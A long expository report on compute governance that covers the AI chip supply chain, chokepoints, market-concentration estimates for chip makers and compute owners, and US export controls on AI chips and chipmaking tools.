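# Chip makers and compute operators as points of control in AI governance

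## How AI chips reach their users, and the two places to regulate them

Advanced AI systems need large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators. These are processors suited to the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI by regulating these chips and the data centres that house them.

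A government can regulate AI chips at two places. It can regulate the vendors, the companies that design, make and sell chips, by deciding what they may sell and to whom. It can also regulate the operators, the cloud companies and AI laboratories that run chips in large numbers, by requiring them to know who uses the chips and for what. The first major US controls applied to vendors. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Either approach is much easier when there are few companies to regulate, and either group may grow.

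### From a design file to a rented chip

Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in 2022. Faster chips now exist, but people still measure compute in H100s, and the chip's path to its users is typical. Nvidia's engineers design the circuits in software. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the H100, as for most advanced AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers in layers, and for the finest patterns it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which is probably the fullest case for compute governance.

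The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and supply data quickly enough to keep it from idling. According to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three firms supply essentially all of it; one is SK Hynix of South Korea. The next step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with very fine wiring between them. TSMC does most of this too, though specialist packaging companies such as Amkor do some.

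Finished chips go to a server assembler, such as Taiwan's Foxconn, which typically puts eight of them into one machine with ordinary processors, networking and power supplies. A data-centre operator then buys thousands of these machines and wires them into a cluster so they can work on one job. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023. Sastry and colleagues calculate that the cluster would use more than 25 megawatts before cooling, based on the 10.2 kilowatts drawn by a single eight-chip machine. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

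In the last step, a laboratory such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents the use of chips and sends its instructions over a network. Cloud companies sell this remote access as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A few developers, including Meta and Google, are large enough to own their chips, but Sastry and colleagues report that most rent. The rented chips can be in a different country from the developer's staff.

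*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracts the relationships among some 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. It describes the result as a network with loops, because firms often hold several roles at once, so the word "chain" is slightly misleading. Google, for example, designs its own AI chip (the tensor processing unit, or TPU), runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models, and rents chips to laboratories that compete with it. "Vendor" and "operator" are therefore names for roles, and one firm can hold both. A rule on chip sales does not cover a chip that its designer installs in its own data centres and never sells.

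### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs needed to build an AI model: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once published, they can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. People are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

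Large concentrations of AI compute are detectable. A cluster that can train a leading model fills an industrial building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and needs permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They acknowledge that detection has limits. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and satellite images do not show what the machines inside are doing. A determined state could also build underground, at extra cost.

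Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable. A chip has a finite capacity, so work that one user runs on it displaces someone else's. When a vendor sells a chip, most of its power to exclude users passes to the operator.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. One can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth between them. American export law relies heavily on one such measure, total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The formula is

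TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of a single kind of step, the multiply-accumulate D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Data sheets by convention count that step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition; hence the 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies.

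In its fastest version the H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That makes MacTOPS about 494.5, and

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that half the entries in a matrix are zero, but the rule uses the ordinary speeds. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 again comes to about 15,800. The rule includes the bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The most tightly controlled class of chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The threshold is lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

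TPP measures peak arithmetic performance but not memory, which can matter as much in use. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its review of some chip sales to China in January, it set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth.

Sastry and colleagues turn last to the concentrated supply chain, where they name ASML, TSMC and Nvidia along with the few large providers that dominate cloud computing. Grouping these made sense for their purpose, which was to show that compute as a whole is governable, but chip makers and operators are few for different reasons. Chip making depends on machines, factories and know-how that take decades to build up, while large data centres take a great deal of capital and electricity. Either concentration can also change without the other. A new chip designer can sell to existing cloud companies without adding an operator,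 and a new data-centre company can buy Nvidia chips without making chip supply less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues warn that the concentration they describe could change, but they do not consider what happens if only one of the two changes.

### What makes a chokepoint

The small number of companies in an industry gives a government leverage only if it has authority over them. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global economic networks, though businesses build them for efficiency, tend to route most traffic through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over those hubs can use them to coerce its adversaries. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it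 was in serious trouble.

Applied to chips, their account gives three conditions for a chokepoint, and the nature of a chip sale suggests a fourth.

A point of control must have few actors. If hundreds of firms do the same thing, a regulator has to find and supervise them all, and missing even one may let users get around the rules.

A chokepoint must also have no ready substitute. This is a separate condition because a market can have one dominant seller and several adequate alternatives. Akimitsu argues that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory meet it, because each is a step in production that a chip maker cannot work around. Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing the input, much more than a higher price, since the input is a small part of the final cost. But substitutes can appear later, and using a chokepoint encourages them. Farrell and Newman, drawing on the historian Heidi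 Tworek, describe how Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

A government can use a chokepoint only if it has jurisdiction over the company, and a law and an agency through which to exercise it. Almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, comes from China, which gives Beijing a chokepoint and leaves other countries vulnerable. When the chokepoints are spread across several countries, their governments have to act together. This is the case for advanced chips, since Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch. The United States has dealt with this partly by extending its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

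Finally, a point of control requires lasting contact with the user. Banks keep returning to SWIFT because they have new messages to send every day, but a chip keeps working for years after the buyer receives it, without the seller's permission.

Farrell and Newman also distinguish two things that a state can do from such a position. It can cut an adversary off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through and learn from it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. (Writers on AI mostly use "chokepoint" for the position itself, whichever of the two a government does there.) A state can have one ability without the other. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could oblige the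 large American companies to hand over information, but the country had no domestic institutions that would have let it demand that other states be cut off.

### A sale and a service

Chip vendors exert control mainly at the point of sale, when they or their government can refuse to supply a buyer. Refusal works without the buyer's cooperation, because a data centre operator in a hostile country can ignore a foreign regulator's letter but cannot run chips it never received. However, the vendor or government must decide based on who the buyer is and a guess about how the chips will be used. The same H100 can train a model with dangerous capabilities or recommend films, so refusing the sale prevents both uses.

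An operator deals with its user for as long as the user rents its chips. It knows who pays, how many chips the job occupies and for how many hours, and it can stop the job while it is running.

An operator knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which helps identify large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach that total in 58 days. A real training run keeps chips well below their peak, so it would probably take more than twice as long. The seller's records show only that 20,000 chips went to a delivery address, and they would look the same if the buyer had split the cluster among a thousand small customers. Only the operator can tell that one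 customer has held all 20,000 chips for four months.

To show regulators what customers are doing, operators would have to monitor and report how their machines are used, and distinguish AI work from everything else. Sastry and colleagues point out that this is necessary and would obviously reduce privacy. An operator also loses control when the customer leaves. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but a single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer chips, which may belong to someone else. Most basically, an operator is a useful point of control only if the government in question has authority over it, a limit that refusing to sell the chips avoids.

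The roles of chip vendors and compute operators overlap somewhat. Vendors keep some contact with their chips through software updates and repairs, and various proposals would build location checks or usage limits into the hardware, giving vendors some of the ongoing control that operators have now. Operators, like vendors, can refuse new customers.

### Four combinations

If vendors and operators can each be few or many, there are four possible situations.

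| | Few operators | Many operators |
|---|---|---|
| **Few vendors** | A handful of companies supply the chips and a handful run most of them. This is roughly the world that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. | Nvidia and TSMC still supply nearly everyone, but the chips sit with neoclouds, national computing centres and ordinary companies. |
| **Many vendors** | Hyperscalers and large laboratories still run most chips, but they buy from competing suppliers or design their own. | Chips come from many sources and go to many owners. |

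The table simplifies in two ways that affect its use. First, "vendors" covers several layers, and chip design can disperse while manufacturing stays concentrated. For example, ten companies could design competing chips and all have TSMC manufacture them. Second, the table does not show how many vendors are within a particular government's reach, which is the number that matters. If one American firm and one Chinese firm each supplied half the world's AI chips, there would be only two vendors, but a buyer the US government had refused could still go to the Chinese firm.

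## How concentrated chip supply and compute ownership are

Economists commonly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

High-bandwidth memory is a convenient example, because three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the whole market. Akimitsu gives it an index of 4,174 and puts the largest firm's share at about 57%. The other two must then hold 43% between them, and their squares must add up to 4,174 − 3,249 = 925, which works for shares of 22% and 21%:

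57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. For memory that is 2.4.

### From design software to the cloud

Akimitsu puts the main layers of the supply chain on this scale, with data as of July 2026.

| Layer | Share of the largest firms | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
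| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The packaging score is 90². Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that the underlying source names, so every score is a lower bound, but the missing 10% of the packaging market could add no more than 100 points. For cloud and design software, the paper's tables give only the combined share of the top three firms, which is too little to recompute the index but enough for a rough check. Three equal firms with 63% of the cloud market would contribute 3 × 21² = 1,323, and any uneven split would contribute more, so the reported 1,410 is plausible. The same calculation for design software gives 1,825, against a reported 2,030. Most of the underlying shares are estimates by market-research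 firms, and Akimitsu warns that they change from quarter to quarter.

On these numbers, chip making is far more concentrated than cloud computing. But the index doesn't account for where the firms are, which can make a large difference. In Akimitsu's figures for developers of leading AI models, the index was about 490 by firm in 2025 but about 5,500 by country in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

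### Why Nvidia's share is anywhere from 60% to 92%

For AI chips, Akimitsu gives the leading firm's share, 86%, but no index. Other figures published for Nvidia in 2026 range from about 60% to 92%, mostly because people are counting different things.

The 92% figure appears in *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia's AI chip supremacy*, an article in The Indian Express, which also reports that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips approached $200 billion in 2025. If that was 92% of all spending on AI chips, all other suppliers combined took in about $17 billion. But the article also reports that Google's chips alone brought in tens of billions. So the 92% probably covers chips sold on the open market and leaves out most of those that cloud companies order for their own data centres.

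Nvidia's share is lower when custom chips are included, at about 70% according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article also includes a forecast that 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 will contain custom chips.

Nvidia's share falls further if one counts computing power instead of money, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while Google pays only what its suppliers charge. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that an H100 sells for about $25,000 and that a TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100. The TPU has about 93% of the H100's peak speed. If the market consisted of one of each chip, Nvidia would have 86% of the revenue and 52% of the computing power.

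Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026 and Google 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,550, equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal firms. The shares are measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's.

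Nvidia's share of all the chips in use is close to its share of one quarter's sales. In data from January 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of all computing power sold since 2022 at over 60%. The installed stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70% of it at any time is less than a year old, and older sales soon have little effect on the share.

Epoch's quarterly estimates for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 61% of computing power for Nvidia and 13% for Google, with an index near 4,200. Nvidia's share has therefore hardly changed in two years, while Google has gained share mainly from the smaller makers. The older 92% figure for Nvidia is a share of revenue, so comparing it with the new 62% share of computing power would wrongly suggest a steep fall. The comparison over time is rough because it combines two editions of the data. The top of Epoch's 90% range is typically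 twice the bottom, and Epoch is least sure about Amazon.

Peak speed is a debatable measure of computing power. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports a newer Epoch measure, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a trained model works through long, many-step tasks. That number depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, made up 50% of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for such work. These shares exclude Nvidia's older chips. But when Epoch tested the calculation on a real model, one of the Blackwell chips reached only about half the predicted throughput.

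The lowest figure in circulation for Nvidia's share, 28%, differs from the others because it covers planned data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, in deals that a handful of leading AI laboratories have announced for 2026 and later. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) takes it from a revised tally by Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* gives 39%, from an earlier version. The six suppliers in the revised tally would give a concentration index of about 2,100, less than half the present one.

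Actual deliveries show some sign of the change. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If every other maker's shipments had stayed flat, Google's share would have risen to about 40% and Nvidia's would have fallen to about 50%. The others presumably grew as well, so the real shift was smaller. Even if they had not grown, the concentration index would have stayed above 4,000, because Google and Nvidia together would have held about 90% of the market.

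### One foundry behind the rivals

All these shares group chips by designer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now design their own AI chips, and TSMC manufactures for all of them, according to Tom's Hardware. If TSMC makes all of Nvidia's and Google's chips, its chips provided at least 88% of the computing power shipped in the second quarter of 2026. The index would then be above 7,700 by manufacturer, compared with 4,550 by designer.

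Less visible companies work between the firms that commission custom AI chips and the manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures explains that Google settles the overall architecture of a TPU, but Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Marvell, another American firm, do about 95% of this work for custom AI chips. The newest chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft also use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory.

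A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's gains some bargaining power over prices and delivery, but still depends on TSMC and the memory makers, and is still exposed to any government that can give those companies orders. Huawei, which American export controls bar from using TSMC, is the main exception among chip suppliers.

### Who owns the chips

The cloud index of 1,410 is a poor measure of how concentrated compute ownership is among operators. It is based on revenue from all cloud services, including a lot of ordinary storage and web hosting, and Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed capacity. It also leaves out Meta, which has no cloud business but owns many AI chips, and the chips that Google keeps for its own use.

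Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the share more loosely at about two-thirds. Google had the largest share, about 25%. If the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five companies contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and somewhat more if those four shares are unequal.

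Five companies, all American, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The market is fairly competitive by the standards of merger law, but a regulator could supervise most AI compute with rules for just those five companies. The remaining 29% came to nearly 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, more than three times what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using.

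These estimates rest on less direct evidence than the sales figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and divides that half among them using analysts' reports and the companies' investment figures. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It groups Chinese owners together and does not try to count smuggled chips.

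The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it, and may not own the building that houses it. Oracle, for instance, leases most of its data centres, fills them with its own chips and rents these to OpenAI. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them on to its own customers, so a neocloud that checked who was renting its chips would find only Microsoft. Outside investors or developers part-own some of Meta's and SpaceX's sites. Epoch counts rented compute as the cloud company's, and assigns ownership based on who controls the chips rather than on strict legal criteria.

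Counting by user gives yet another picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading laboratories were using in December 2025:

| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Where most of the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
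| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its parent, SpaceX |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Allowing for the weeks or months that chips take to install, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the time, so the five were using a little under 40%. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and videos, and other uses. A rule that applied only to the leading laboratories would miss more than half of the world's AI compute, though it would cover most of the companies able to train the most advanced models.

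That share is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five, if chip production kept up.

It is not always clear which company is using a chip. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the laboratory may be unable to redirect to other work. Including or excluding these chips can change a laboratory's total by 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Counts by owner can also miss changes in control. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor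 xAI. xAI still owned the chips, but Anthropic now decided how to use them.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google is the hardest company to classify because it both designs chips and operates compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* finds that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running the Gemini models for corporate customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as search and advertising. Google is now also a chip vendor, supplying TPUs for data centres that, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic is building for itself.

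Google's chips therefore appear in both sets of figures. Each TPU that Google installs in its own data centers lowers Nvidia's share of chip design and raises Google's share of compute ownership. A TPU that Anthropic buys lowers Google's share of ownership instead. Epoch's figures to the end of 2025 do not separate the TPUs Google keeps from those it sells, and they will overstate Google's share of ownership as outside sales grow unless Epoch starts to separate them.

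Amazon looks more like an operator that makes some of its own chips. Its chief executive told analysts in July 2026 that its chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it stood alone, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. That figure presumably counts Amazon's own cloud as a paying customer. Amazon has begun to sell chips to others, but it remains one of Nvidia's largest buyers, and its best-known Trainium chips are in its own data centres in Indiana, where Anthropic rents them. A regulator who wanted to know what those chips were doing would go to Amazon as their operator, and would learn little more from it as their designer.

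Huawei designs the Ascend chips, sells them to Chinese customers and runs its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A firm of that size has little effect on a concentration index. Huawei matters more to the American government than its share suggests, because the government can neither license nor inspect it as a vendor or an operator. The Chinese government has authority over Huawei in both roles.

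### Which combination describes late 2026

Chip supply and compute ownership are still best described as concentrated in a few vendors and a few operators. This description is best supported for manufacturing, where TSMC, three memory makers and ASML have no substitutes of comparable size. It is also fairly well supported for design, because two firms supply almost nine-tenths of the computing power, and the conclusion would hold even if that share were wrong by ten points either way. If the data centres in the announced deals are built, design will spread across five or six companies in the next few years, nearly all of them customers of TSMC.

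The number of operators is less certain, mainly because the ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. If the stock of compute tripled again in 2026, two-thirds of it is newer than the data. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales to companies outside the top five grew faster than its sales to those five, which hints at a change. But the five would have fallen below half of the world's compute by the end of 2026 only if they took less than about 40% of the new chips. In that quarter they still bought slightly over half of what Nvidia sold to data centres, and Google and Amazon also kept nearly all of their own chips.

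## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking

The United States uses the concentration of chip supply mainly through export controls, which require exporters to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods and buyers require a licence and how it will judge applications. The performance limits for AI chips have hardly changed since October 2023, but American policy on granting licences has changed several times.

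### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security limits both a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The density limit is meant to stop designers from avoiding the TPP limit of 4,800 by splitting one large chip into several small ones and wiring them together. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the most tightly controlled class if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. A second, less strict class starts at a density of 1.6 for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and at 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

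Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fit just under these limits. Its published peak is 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368,

which is slightly below 2,400. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores, so it has the same area of silicon and a density of 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9, slightly below 3.2. When Nvidia announced it in November 2023, it could sell the chip in China without a licence.

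The first controls, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 it switched to the present limits. A fixed threshold tends to encourage chipmakers to design products just below it, which buyers can legally purchase for about a year before BIS revises the rules.

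### Destination and headquarters

The chances of getting a licence depend on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) adopted a presumption of denial for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters also need a licence for another group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but BIS presumes approval. In November 2026 the government added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, according to *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times).

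The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews export license applications for AI chips based on where the buyer is headquartered, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore orders H100s, BIS treats the license application as though the chips were going to China. This works only if BIS can identify the parent company, and a nominally independent company buying on a Chinese firm's behalf would avoid this rule.

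BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with a much wider range of goods. The list covers only the legal entities it names, so a company can get around it by reorganising. Huawei, for instance, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, reportedly along with some of its research teams. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American firms. A later rule extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026, a period of one year that it could extend.

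### Companies outside the United States

Nvidia is an American company, so BIS can regulate it directly. But if a Chinese company designs a chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the finished chip goes to Shanghai, no American company is party to the sale.

The foreign direct product rule covers such a sale. It applies American export law to a foreign-made good if the good is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC uses American machines, so its chips qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each version of the rule applies only to particular combinations of goods, destinations and users. TSMC would need an American licence for the chip in this example if it exceeded the performance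 limits.

BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, applying it to any firm that used American technology to make chips for the company. It added versions for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and for chipmaking machines in 2024. The 2024 version covers some foreign machines just because they contain a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. The rule's reach therefore depends on nearly every advanced factory continuing to use American tools and software. It also depends on foreign companies having something to lose if they disobey.

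| What the United States controls | Companies the control acts through | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Direct |
| Manufacture of other firms' designs | TSMC | Foreign direct product rule |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Foreign direct product rule for the two Korean firms, direct for Micron |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Dutch and Japanese controls, negotiated with Washington; direct for Applied Materials |
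| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys | Direct |

Since December 2024, the controls have also required a licence for memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. Each of the five stacks in an H100 moves about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so the limit also covers memory well behind the current generation. The requirement does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so an H20 exported to China could contain memory that SK Hynix could not sell there separately.

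Separate sales of high-bandwidth memory matter because Huawei needs it for its Ascend chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts consider memory a key chokepoint for Ascend production, and that the Chinese government has pressed for looser controls. But as of September 2025, BIS had not put ChangXin Memory Technologies, the firm leading China's efforts to make such memory, on the Entity List, so the firm could keep buying American chipmaking tools.

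The most important decision about chipmaking machines came from the Dutch government, which blocked exports of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, this should in principle keep China from making the most advanced chips, those of the two- and three-nanometre generations. China can still use older deep-ultraviolet machines, although the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of those too. In *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony to a House subcommittee, former White House and State Department official McGuire (2025) calls controls on chipmaking machines and advanced chips among the most powerful tools available to American policymakers.

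Chipmaking machines and design software have one advantage over chips as points of control, which is that buyers still need the vendor after the sale. A lithography machine needs servicing, and a design program needs a new software key when its licence expires. BIS treats such a key as an export of the program, so a vendor can lose permission to renew it.

China also has chokepoints. In 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to Chinese customers. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

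### TSMC and the chips it makes for others

TSMC has been legally barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

Foundries cannot easily detect an order for a restricted chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told them to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). Customers could misstate a chip's performance, and their contracts might forbid the foundry to study the design files. They could also order a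 modest die and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

The January 2025 rule shifts the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance.
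- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry can estimate the number of transistors without relying on the customer:

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres.

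An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, or 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die of about 305 square millimetres, a little more than a third of the H100's size, would hold 30 billion. The foundry estimates the transistor count using the highest density its process can print, so the estimate will usually be too high. A designer would find it much harder to hide a die's size from the company making it than to give a false performance figure.

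Many ordinary processors have more than 30 billion transistors, but the rule exempts most of them because their designers count as authorised. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to report certain information through the foundry. The rule also required these designers to apply for formal approval after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed that date. For now, the rule mainly burdens Chinese designers and newcomers based outside Taiwan and the allied countries.

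The foundry rule covers companies that a rule on Nvidia would miss. A new firm that designs a competitive AI chip will probably have it made at TSMC, where the same presumption will apply. The rule has no practical effect on a Chinese foundry making chips for Chinese customers.

### The H200 and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened the controls. In 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China, but that August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, provided the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is not allowed to charge for licences. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's total processing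 performance (TPP) equals the H100's and is nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

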